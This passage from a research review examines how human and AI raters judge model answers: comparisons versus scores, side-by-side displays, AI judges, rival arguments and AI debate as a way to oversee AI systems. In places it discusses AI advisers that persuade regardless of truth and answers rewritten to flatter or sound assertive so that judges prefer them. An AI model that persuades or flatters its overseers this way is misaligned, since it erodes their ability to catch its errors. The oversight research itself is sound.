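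D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, apply this view to OpenAI's public documents since 2017. They argue that RLHF falls short of the standards of survey research, including in how developers define the population that raters should represent and in whether the questions measure what they are meant to. They also compare RLHF to content moderation, because the instructions tell raters in advance what good behavior is. Better instructions may make labels more consistent by replacing raters' views with the developer's.

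Raters' own opinions can also bias their labels, for example when they judge whether a political statement is biased. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju measured this in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* by comparing crowd workers' opinions on a topic with their labels. They examined remedies in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019). A reminder is easy to add, but one that only tells workers to set their opinions aside is the same kind of instruction as the appeal to fairness that failed in 1984.

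*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes checks that could help a developer choose between remedies:

| Check | What a failure suggests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item in a later session | The rater may have no real preference | Drop the label or give it less weight |
| Ask the same thing in different words | The rater forms a preference on the spot | Redesign the question |
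| Change the order of presentation | The rater may be saving effort | Change the interface or screen raters |
| Compare how groups of raters use a criterion | They understand it differently | Clarify the criterion |

One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each is consistent over time, repeating items won't reveal the difference. A clearer guideline might resolve it, but a new layout probably won't.

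These checks can change a dataset substantially. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts weren't necessarily right, since inconsistent raters may differ from consistent ones in their values as well as in how carefully they rate.

### Equal time

None of these experiments varies instructions and interface design independently while keeping rater time equal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the question along with the training, and their trained raters took about twice as long as untrained ones. Duan and colleagues set a minimum time for thinking again, but the workers who considered the opposite had a different task, which could take more or less time. Beck and colleagues varied design and pay independently. Kern and colleagues gave everyone the same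 instructions, but some layouts required twice as many screens as others.

Training takes a rater's time once, while an extra question in the interface takes time on every pair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set their payments to match $15 an hour and paid $7.50 for the session with training and $3.75 for the one without, which implies that training took about 15 minutes. A question that takes five seconds would add about four minutes over 50 pairs, but nearly seven hours over 5,000. Training therefore takes more time than such a question in a short experiment and less in a long project, provided raters stay and remember what they learned.

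A fair comparison would give every group the same total hours, including time spent on the training course, and let groups with a faster interface use the time they save to label more items or collect second opinions. It would also need a group that gets both the new interface and the training, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. In Pulakos's experiment with two rating forms, training helped most when it suited the form.

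## Whether comparisons are more accurate and consistent than scores

Researchers in crowdsourcing, translation and AI feedback have directly compared scoring answers with choosing between them, and their results are mixed. Some of the confusion arises because a comparison usually changes two things at once, since the rater both sees a second answer and picks a winner. Seeing the second answer seems to account for more of the benefit.

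### Seven tasks in two formats

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each experiment had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned either to give a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number.

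The researchers then converted the numbers into choices so that they could count errors in the same way. For example, they treated a worker who estimated 300 miles for one pair of cities and 500 for the next as having chosen the second. A tie counted as half an error. The times in the table are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error when choosing | Error when scoring | Time when choosing | Time when scoring |
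|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distances between US cities** | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| **Areas of circles** | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| **Pitch of piano notes** | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| **Spelling mistakes in paragraphs** | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| **Ages of people in photographs** | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| **Relevance of image-search results** | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| **Quality of product taglines** | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

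Shah and colleagues found that choosing between items produced fewer errors and took less time than scoring them in all seven tasks. They conclude that people don't compare items by scoring each one first. If people did, their scores would contain all the information in their choices and more, because scoring two items also puts them in order. When workers estimated distances in miles, the order of their estimates was wrong 46% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 17% for workers who only had to say which distance was longer.

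The gain varied widely. It was large for distances in miles and for the frequency of a piano note, which few people can put a number on. It was small for ages, which everyone measures in years, and smaller still for taglines, where the two-point gap could be due to chance. This fits Hsee's explanation that a second item helps most when people have no sense of the scale. Scoring an AI answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness is probably closer to the tagline task than to the distance task.

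Of the seven tasks, the spelling task is the closest to checking an AI answer for mistakes, and raters who chose between two paragraphs still got 40% of the pairs wrong. Seeing a second paragraph doesn't help a rater find the misspelled words in the first. These raters took about a quarter of the time that the scorers did, so many of them may have skimmed instead of counting. If developers switch from scores to choices to save money, their raters might also form an overall impression of two answers without checking either.

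The image-search task resembles the work of people who rate search engines. Workers saw results for the query "Internet" and either scored their relevance from 0 to 100 or picked the more relevant of two. The search results and the taglines had no correct answers, so "error" in those two rows is how often workers contradicted one another. For the search results, this rate was 27% with scores and 22% with choices. This is modest evidence, from a single query, that choosing makes relevance judgments more consistent, but it doesn't show whether choosing makes them more accurate.

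### When a cruder label wins

A choice between two items contains less information than a score, because it has only two possible values (one bit), while a score from 0 to 100 has about a hundred. Developers therefore need to know when a less noisy choice is more useful than a more detailed but noisier score. Shah and colleagues worked this out using a simple model of each.

Suppose raters produce n labels for d items. In the scoring model, each score is the item's true quality plus a random error with a typical size of σ. Each item receives n/d scores, and averaging them leaves

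expected squared error per item = σ² × d / n

With 10 items, 200 scores and a typical error of 15 points, the expected squared error of an item's average score is 15² × 10 / 200, or 11.25. The average will be off by about 3.4 points, the square root of that figure.

For choices, Shah and colleagues used a version of Thurstone's model in which every comparison is equally noisy. They proved that the error of the best possible estimate follows the same pattern:

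expected squared error per item = k × σ² × d / n

Here σ is the noise in a comparison, and k is a multiplier that allows for the information a choice leaves out. Doubling the number of labels halves the error under both methods, so collecting more labels doesn't change which is more accurate. Comparisons are more accurate if scores are noisier by enough to outweigh k.

The proof only places k within a very wide range, from 0.0002 to 80 at its narrowest. Choices are certain to be more accurate only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in the scores (9² is roughly 80), and scores are certain to be more accurate only if the choices are at least about 70 times as noisy. Most real tasks probably fall between these limits, where the theory doesn't show which method is more accurate.

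Shah and colleagues therefore went back to three tasks with known answers. They repeatedly drew five workers from each version and used their labels to estimate the true values, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The table shows the average squared error of these estimates and how well the estimates matched the correct order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Task | Squared error, choosing | Squared error, scoring | Match with true order, choosing | Match with true order, scoring |
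|---|---|---|---|---|
| **City distances** | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| **Piano notes** | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
| **Spelling mistakes** | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

Choices recovered the order better than scores in every task, but they gave clearly better estimates of the values only for distances. Scores gave very slightly better estimates for spelling mistakes, and the gap for piano notes was small compared with the variation between samples of workers. A developer who only wants to rank answers has more reason to use choices than one who wants to know how good each answer is.

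They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise in each before choosing one. For AI feedback, this would mean a pilot on prompts that experts have already checked.

### Two translations on the screen

Shah and colleagues had no group of workers who saw items in pairs but judged each one separately. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) included such a group in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, which compared three ways for professional translators to judge news translations from Chinese into English and from English into German.

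The first method was Multidimensional Quality Metrics, the standard in the field. The translator saw one translation, highlighted each error, and records its type and severity, and a formula turned these marks into a score. In the second, the translator marked errors in the same way but saw two translations of the same passage side by side. In the third, the translator saw two translations and only said whether one was better or much better than the other, or whether they were about the same.

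The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways. For each pair, the researchers worked out which translation each translator had ranked higher. They then measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Marking errors in one translation | Marking errors in two, side by side | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|---|
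| **Agreement, Chinese to English** | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| **Agreement, English to German** | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| **Ties, Chinese to English** | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| **Ties, English to German** | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Choosing a winner barely changed agreement. The only sizeable increase came when translators into German still marked the errors in each text but could see both texts together. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing is harder than it looks, because a translator has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, whereas marking errors breaks the judgment into steps. Even so, they don't consider the increase in agreement among these experts significant.

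The side-by-side display had a much larger effect on how consistently each translator marked errors. Two systems often make the same mistake in the same passage, and a translator should mark it in both. If the translator misses it in only one, that system looks better than it is. The table shows how often translators highlighted the same words in both translations when the two shared an error.

| | Marking one at a time | Marking side by side |
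|---|---|---|
| **Chinese to English, pairs on the same screen** | 27% | 68% |
| **English to German, pairs on the same screen** | 45% | 79% |
| **Chinese to English, other pairs** | 27% | 47% |
| **English to German, other pairs** | 46% | 64% |

The last two rows cover pairs of systems that the translators never saw together, and consistency rose there too. Song and colleagues think that comparing translations side by side may have sharpened the translators' general standards. Another possible explanation is that the translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, when they had more experience and had already seen the passages. If these factors raised consistency by the same amount for all pairs, only about half of the increase for pairs on the same screen came from seeing them together, which would still be a gain of 16 to 21 percentage points.

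Marks can be consistent without being accurate, since a translator who sees two translations side by side can copy a mistaken mark from one to the other. But the translators may also have noticed more errors this way. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 Chinese-to-English passages from one system and found many accuracy errors that the translators had marked side by side but had not marked when they saw the translation alone.

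The experiment also gives some evidence against a contrast effect, in which a strong item makes its neighbor look worse. Translators marked GPT-4's German translations twice, once beside an online service's translations and once beside human ones. GPT-4's average score was almost the same both times.

These passages were short, averaging about 32 words in one set and 72 in the other, and agreement in both side-by-side formats was highest for the shortest ones. AI answers are often several times longer. If agreement keeps falling with length, seeing a second answer may help raters less when each answer is a full page.

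Choosing has a clear cost advantage over marking errors. Song and colleagues estimate that it is about a third cheaper than marking one translation at a time. For every pair of Chinese-to-English systems, it also ranked the two in the same order as marking did. A developer who only needs to know which of two models is better can save that money, but won't learn what is wrong with either.

Schools have used *comparative judgment* for a similar purpose. Teachers pick the better of two pieces of writing, and a statistical model like Thurstone's turns many such choices into a scale. Song and colleagues cite research, including a 2022 study by Pinot de Moira, Wheadon and Christodoulou that compared the method with rubric-based marking, as evidence that it makes teachers' assessments more consistent and more accurate. However, an essay has no true mark, so accuracy here can only mean agreement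 with some other human judgment. The scale also depends on many pooled choices, which most AI feedback datasets lack.

### A study in which scores agreed better

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, came to a less favorable conclusion about comparisons. They had university students fluent in German and English judge English translations of TED talks. Sixteen students scored 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Another 14 saw the same translations in 400 pairs and picked the better one or "no preference". The researchers repeated some items to check whether students agreed with their own earlier judgments.

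| Krippendorff's alpha | Scoring | Choosing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with oneself** | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| **Agreement between raters** | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| **After adjusting for each rater's use of the scale** | 0.28 | (not applicable) |
| **After also dropping the most disputed items** | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| **After instead keeping only the most self-consistent raters** | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The large advantage for scoring in the last row is based on 8 of the 16 scorers and 5 of the 14 choosers, and the researchers used a different cutoff for each group. Before any adjustment, the two formats did equally well. Choosers were somewhat more consistent with themselves, but with so few raters the difference wasn't statistically significant.

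Even a tie with scoring is a poor result for choosing, because Kreutzer and colleagues had selected pairs that favored it. The translations in each pair were similar in length but differed clearly in quality according to an automatic measure. The students also rated choosing only slightly easier than scoring, at 5.7 compared with 4.8 on a ten-point scale of ease.

Scores did well partly because the researchers could correct them. Some students gave high scores to everything and others gave low ones. Subtracting each student's average score and dividing by the spread of that student's scores removed much of this difference. The main theoretical advantage of a comparison is that it cancels out strictness automatically, but this simple calculation can give scores much of the same benefit. It works only if each rater scores a fair number of items and the sets given to different raters are of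 similar overall quality. Otherwise, a rater who received mostly bad answers would look strict.

There is no such correction for raters who disagree about what matters. The five remaining choosers agreed with themselves at 0.73 but with one another at only 0.39, which suggests they had stable but different standards. One may have cared most about fluency and another about missing words. Having raters choose doesn't remove that kind of disagreement, although guidelines might.

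Items that are easy to score can also be hard to compare. Two bad translations may each deserve a 2, and raters who score them separately will agree. But if the same raters are asked which is better, they have to decide whether a mistranslated word is worse than a garbled clause. Students who compared translations said they had the most trouble with pairs that were similar or similarly bad. When the researchers dropped the most disputed items, agreement among raters who compared translations rose above agreement among those who scored them.

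Part of the gap may come from the statistic. Krippendorff's alpha treats scores of 4 and 5 as nearly the same. A choice has only three possible values, so two raters who see a small difference in opposite ways count as disagreeing completely. Alphas for the two formats are therefore roughly comparable at best.

The results of Kreutzer and colleagues and of Song and colleagues are closer than they first appear, because in both studies asking raters to choose a winner left agreement roughly unchanged. Kreutzer and colleagues also found that a reward model learned more from the scores than from the choices, but that test did not measure agreement.

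### Helping raters find the differences

Side-by-side displays also vary in how much work they leave to the rater. A rater comparing two long answers has to remember the first while reading the second, then look back and forth for matching points. DxHF, the prototype that breaks answers into linked claims, is meant to reduce this work. It lists the claims in two columns, labels each link with a keyword, and uses paler gray for claims that a second model rates as less relevant to the user's question.

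*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested its tool on 160 people, who each judged five pairs of answers with it and five as plain text. Participants picked the answer the researchers counted as correct 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with plain text, but took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. The accuracy gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded judgments participants were completely certain about.

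The "correct" answer was the one that earlier raters had preferred in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Shi and colleagues describe these labels as the most popular votes, so accuracy here means agreement with those raters, who had compared plain texts. If they preferred a fluent answer that contained a mistake, a participant who used DxHF to spot the mistake and chose the other answer would be marked wrong. The experiment also used only ten pairs of answers, none of which required specialist knowledge, so it provides little evidence about difficult factual questions.

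Participants might have done just as well if they had spent the extra 18 seconds on the plain texts. A follow-up with 36 people tested which features mattered. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full tool, 65.7% without the connecting lines and about 63% without the gray shading. Each figure is based on 108 judgments, so removing the lines reduced the number of correct judgments by one. Participants still rated the full version as the most useful.

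Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their design, which breaks up the text, is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that the separate claims could mislead someone who didn't also read the whole answer. The gray shading also gives a model some control over what raters notice. If the model fades the sentence that contains the error, it could do so for every rater.

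### Comparing groups

Showing raters more than two items is another way to get more information from a comparison. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for judging short videos of simulated robots. A chart places videos of similar movements close together. The rater selects two groups, removes any video that doesn't fit, and says which group is closer to the desired behavior.

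Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning used the group interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each. They had to teach a one-legged robot to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker, so the researchers could check every preference against a known rule. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of its preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise interface.

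Most of those preferences are inferred, however. If a rater prefers a group of eight videos to a group of five, the system matches videos across the groups to make eight pairs and records the same preference for each, although the rater never compared those videos individually. This works if every video in the better group beats every video in the worse one. When the groups overlap, one hasty judgment produces several wrong labels. The researchers had tried recording all 40 possible pairs, but the robots they trained that way often got stuck on mediocre behavior.

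Participants found the group interface more useful but harder to use, and one described it as more mentally demanding. It also relies on material that people can judge at a glance. A rater can see that eight robots fell over without studying each one, but would have to read eight chatbot answers before judging them as a group. Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their design would scale to language models, whose outputs vary much more. Ranking four to nine answers, as the InstructGPT raters did, also yields many pairs from one screen, but unlike the group interface, it requires the rater to place every answer.

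### Order and ties

Every comparison has to put one answer on the left or show one first, and this can bias the result when raters have no clear preference. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers from an old model and a new one that are equally good. The rater prefers the old model's answer in 40 pairs and the new model's in another 40, and picks the left-hand answer in the remaining 20 to save time. If the developer always puts the new model's answer on the left, the new model wins 60 of the 100 comparisons and appears to be an improvement.

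Putting the answers in random order fixes the total, because the rater's lazy choices now favor each model about equally, but twenty of the labels still record where an answer was on the screen. A reward model will be trained on them as if they were preferences. To find such labels, a developer can show a few pairs again later in reverse order. A rater who picks the left-hand answer both times probably has no preference. It is uncertain how common this is among people who judge AI answers, so the check is worth the few extra comparisons.

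Allowing ties would let the rater be honest about those 20 pairs, but it would also give a tired rater an easy way out of pairs that deserve more thought. Forced choices can pick up preferences too weak for anyone to report. If 100 people would all call two answers equal, but 60 of them choose the first when they have to pick, the preference is probably real. Detecting it requires many raters for each pair, because one person's forced choice between near-equals is not much better than a coin toss.

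In Song and colleagues' study, translators who marked errors in one translation at a time gave two translations equal scores in only about 7% of cases. When the same translators could see both, they treated 12% to 19% of pairs as equal. Some of the differences between the separate scores were probably accidental, such as when a translator noticed an error in one text but overlooked it in the other. A coarse scale has the opposite effect, creating ties where there is a real difference.

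Too many ties can also hide a difference. For one pair of English-to-German systems, translators who only had to choose the better translation called 37% of their comparisons ties. Their remaining choices slightly favored one system, while both error-marking methods favored the other. That slight preference was well within the range of chance, so it doesn't contradict the other two results, but a developer relying on it would have learned almost nothing about which system was better.

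A tie is more useful if the rater gives a reason for it. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that their "no preference" option didn't show whether both translations were good or both were bad. Separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad" would record this and take raters almost no extra time. They would also give the developer a rough absolute label without a second question.

### Automated judges

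Developers increasingly use language models as judges, which raises the same dispute over formats. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliably a single AI judge could tell systems apart with unlimited prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the limit was 0.99 for choosing between two answers. For scoring answers one at a time, it was 0.60 to 0.79, or 0.80 to 0.93 with only current models as judges. But when judges chose between answers, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often if its answer came first. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote losing answers to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing their content. This reversed about 35% of the judges' choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by their scores. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges nearly always gave them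 the same score but rarely declared a tie when choosing between them. However, scoring can also produce ties when one answer is better. In *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), judges had to distinguish answers that made proper use of a user's history from answers that didn't. Scoring put the right answer ahead in 63.0% of pairs and tied in another 35.9%, while choosing was correct in 89.0%. Breaking the ties at random would have raised scoring to about 81%, so much of the gap arose because the scores were too coarse to separate the answers.

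These results from tests on models may not hold for people. Human raters may gain less from a second answer because they are better at judging one alone. Two people who judged single answers from Liu and colleagues' benchmark recognized an average of 76% of the errors, compared with 68% for the best AI judge with published results, and they wrongly objected to far fewer good answers. But people get tired and their standards drift over a long session, whereas a model usually judges each item afresh. Comparison cancels out some of that drift, a benefit those tests can't measure. People can also look back and forth between two answers, so the order of the answers may affect them differently than it affects models.

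Irrelevant features are the hardest case to predict. Tripathi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and others in which an assertive tone influenced people too, but that doesn't show whether seeing two answers makes the problem worse. For flattery, Li and Hsee's experiments suggest that seeing two answers might reduce the problem. Showing human raters the same rewritten answers, singly and in pairs, would test this directly.

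## Whether seeing the rival answer helps raters catch a wrong one

The translators and crowd workers who compared items usually had no reason to favor either one. People who oversee an AI often have a reason to favor its answer. They have seen it, they know the AI is usually right, and they may know too little about the subject to check. Deferring is reasonable for such a rater, but labels that repeat the AI's answers can't correct its mistakes. Showing the rater a case for the other answer might make them defer less, but it might also lead them to reject correct answers, so an experiment has to measure both effects.

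### Arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran such an experiment with 192 online participants. Each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Most knew little about these subjects, and only 55% of their first guesses were right. They could then chat with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but could not look anything up elsewhere. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

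Participants first gave a probability for each answer. Half then read two arguments from the model, one for each answer, before chatting. The other half went straight to the chat. Afterwards everyone gave a new probability, and the researchers counted a response as correct if it put more than 50% on the right answer.

| | Read both arguments | Chat only | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final accuracy (AI alone: 75%)** | 73% | 69% | Yes |
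| **Shift toward the AI's answer, in log-odds** | 1.07 | 1.60 | Partly |
| **Accuracy when the AI was wrong** | Higher (p < 0.001) | Lower | No |
| **Brier score (lower is better)** | 0.376 | 0.329 | Yes |

The last column matters because researchers who search their data after the fact can find patterns that arose by chance. Such *exploratory* results need confirming in a second experiment. The result that most favors showing a rival argument, the improvement on questions the AI got wrong, was exploratory.

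In the planned test, reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants improved on their first guesses by similar amounts with or without them. Those who only chatted did significantly worse than the AI would have done alone, while those who read both arguments roughly matched it.

Reading both arguments made people less trusting. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). A shift of 1.60 would take someone from 50% to 83% confidence in the AI's answer, while a shift of 1.07 would take them to 74%. The planned statistical model included this difference, and an exploratory test confirmed it. Recchia and colleagues had also predicted that the arguments would help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they found no significant evidence of this. The arguments seem to have lowered trust in general, which was enough to lower confidence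 in some wrong answers to below 50%.

Across both groups, participants gave the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the AI was wrong. The researchers read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model supported the correct answer during the chat, despite having chosen the wrong one earlier. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. The others included slips and lucky guesses. Looking for contradictions may not work on a more capable model whose replies are consistent.

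The experiment also changed the instructions along with the display. Participants who received both arguments were told that at least one must contain a flaw, and that finding a flaw in one did not prove the other right. A developer could give this sound advice without showing any arguments. No group received the warning alone, so the warning may account for some of the lower trust.

### Why caution can lower a score

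The *Brier score* measures how good a person's probabilities are. For a single answer, it is

Brier score = (probability given to the answer − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A rater who gives 80% to an answer scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every score. Recchia and colleagues don't specify which version they used, so only the comparison between their groups is informative.

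People who read both arguments had worse Brier scores even though they were at least as accurate. The table shows how this can happen, using two imaginary raters who know nothing about the subject. One always puts 80% on the AI's answer and the other always puts 60%.

| | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting rater (80%)** | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| **Cautious rater (60%)** | 0.21 | 0.26 |

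The cautious rater scores slightly worse when the AI is right three times in four and much better when it is right half the time. Recchia and colleagues explain their result the same way and warn that it may not hold where the AI is less reliable. A Brier score from an experiment therefore reflects the AI's error rate as much as the display.

### When the display pays

Accuracy depends on the error rate too. Suppose the AI is wrong on a share e of the items. A rival argument raises raters' accuracy on those items by g, and lowers it by l on the items where the AI is right. Then

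change in overall accuracy = e × g − (1 − e) × l

and the display pays when

e × g > (1 − e) × l

If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, there are three right answers for every wrong one, so raters' overall accuracy improves only if their gain on wrong answers is more than three times their loss on right ones.

Recchia and colleagues show the gain on wrong answers only in a plot, but it can be estimated from the overall figures. The two groups' overall accuracy differed by about 4 points. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, so if the arguments did no harm when it was right, they must have raised accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. If they lowered accuracy by 2 points when it was right, the gain must have been about 22 points. The researchers found no clear loss on right answers, but their experiment could easily have missed a 2-point loss.

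Even this small loss would matter a great deal if the AI made fewer errors. The table shows the effect of a 22-point gain and a 2-point loss at other error rates, assuming raters would react the same way.

| AI's error rate | Gain from wrong answers | Loss from right answers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 5.5 | 1.5 | +4.0 |
| **10%** | 2.2 | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| **5%** | 1.1 | 1.9 | −0.8 |

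The break-even point in this example is an error rate of about 8%. A developer could therefore show rival arguments only for items the AI is likely to get wrong, if it can identify them. Even at an error rate of 5%, the display would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did at least twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with drug doses.

The same arithmetic explains why people with an AI did worse than the AI alone. Participants caught 72 of the 192 wrong answers, which added about 9 points to the accuracy they would have had by always deferring to the AI. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of the right answers, which took away 13 points.

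### Looking for confirmation

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers gave an initial probability, saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then began their research. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

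The list of suggested questions didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert somewhere useful. More worryingly, doing research made both groups more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The same was true of later participants, who could earn $15 for every correct answer. The researchers suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the AI's claims, although an explanation can contain many true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion.

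Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their individual scores varied far more, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so the comparison is only weak evidence that seeing the AI's answer may pull both good and bad researchers toward the AI's own level of accuracy.

### Showing several candidate answers

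An interface can also list an AI's most likely answers without arguing at length for each. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, with a brief explanation of each. They used this display only for the questions on which the model was least confident, and it got 38% of those right.

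In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed raters up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model for each of 3,957 items, including factual questions, transcripts that might contain lies, and plans that might be unsafe. They put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence so that raters wouldn't just choose the answer it rated highest. Both teams compared these raters with raters who had no AI help.

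| | Change when the AI was wrong | Change when the AI was right | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Xu and colleagues, two candidates** | +5.3 points (not significant) | +17.4 points | +9.9 points |
| **Shi and colleagues, up to three candidates** | −16.1 points | +7.3 points | −0.8 points |

In both studies, the candidates helped raters most when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues' raters became more accurate mainly by adopting correct suggestions, rather than by rejecting wrong ones. In the larger study, overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on items the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the display had no effect and miss the loss of many corrections that make human oversight useful.

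Even with the ranking hidden, raters who picked from the list still seldom chose the right answer when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right. They did so 11% of the time on one of the lie-detection datasets and 16% on a dataset about emotional intelligence. Raters were presumably drawn to the wrong answer for the same reasons the model ranked it first. Hirt and Markman's baseball followers ignored an implausible alternative, and the correct answer may have looked implausible to these raters.

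These results don't show that a second candidate does harm. The raters without AI help saw no AI answer, so the fall in accuracy combines the influence of the AI's answer with any reduction in that influence from seeing its rivals. A group that saw only the top candidate might have done even worse. Shi and colleagues also warn that they didn't design the comparison to establish cause and effect. On some factual items, the model that supplied the candidates couldn't search the web, while the benchmark version could.

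AI advice can also help people who see no rival answer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed default judgments with the help of an AI recommendation for each legal requirement. Default judgments are court rulings against a party who fails to respond. The reviewers accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad advice. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, so they had a lot to gain from following it.

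### Two AIs arguing

Researchers have taken the use of rival answers furthest in *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge picks the winner. Unlike someone who reads two separate arguments, the judge also sees each side attack the other's claims. Supporters of the method hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

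Early results, reviewed by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. But in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar setup and found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. With a single adviser, judges did worse when the adviser was more persuasive, because they agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong.

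Hiding the text gives debaters something useful to tell the judge. Two later studies tested debate on topics where judges already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, on scientific and technical developments that few people know much about. They aimed for about half the participants in every condition to start with a false general belief about the topic.

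| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| **Rahman and colleagues, debate** | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| **Rahman and colleagues, single adviser** | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| **Carro and colleagues, debate** | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| **Carro and colleagues, single adviser** | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both trials favor debate, but the 16-point gain in the 2026 trial is weaker evidence than it seems. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. If participants had merely lost faith in their false beliefs and guessed, the group would have gained almost nine points. The final scores for debate and the single adviser were about nine points apart, and chance could explain that gap because the groups had only around 90 and 80 people, judging by the percentages.

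The COVID-19 trial provides firmer evidence, with 448 sessions of each type. Debate helped people with mainstream views most. They finished 15 points higher after a debate than after hearing one adviser, and they abandoned a correct first answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Among skeptics, the advantage was under five points and not statistically significant.

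Judges can still favor the side that performs better over the side with the better case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that among 369 judges, rhetoric moved verdicts about 9 points toward the side using it.

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

In all these comparisons of debate with a single adviser, the researchers assigned the adviser a wrong answer about half the time. This balances good and bad advice, and it imitates an AI that has learned to persuade people regardless of the truth. But it also makes the single adviser a weak baseline, because someone who always believes it will be right only about 50% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who always believes Recchia and colleagues' AI.

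Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how much this matters. Their judges answered once before hearing the adviser and once afterwards.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
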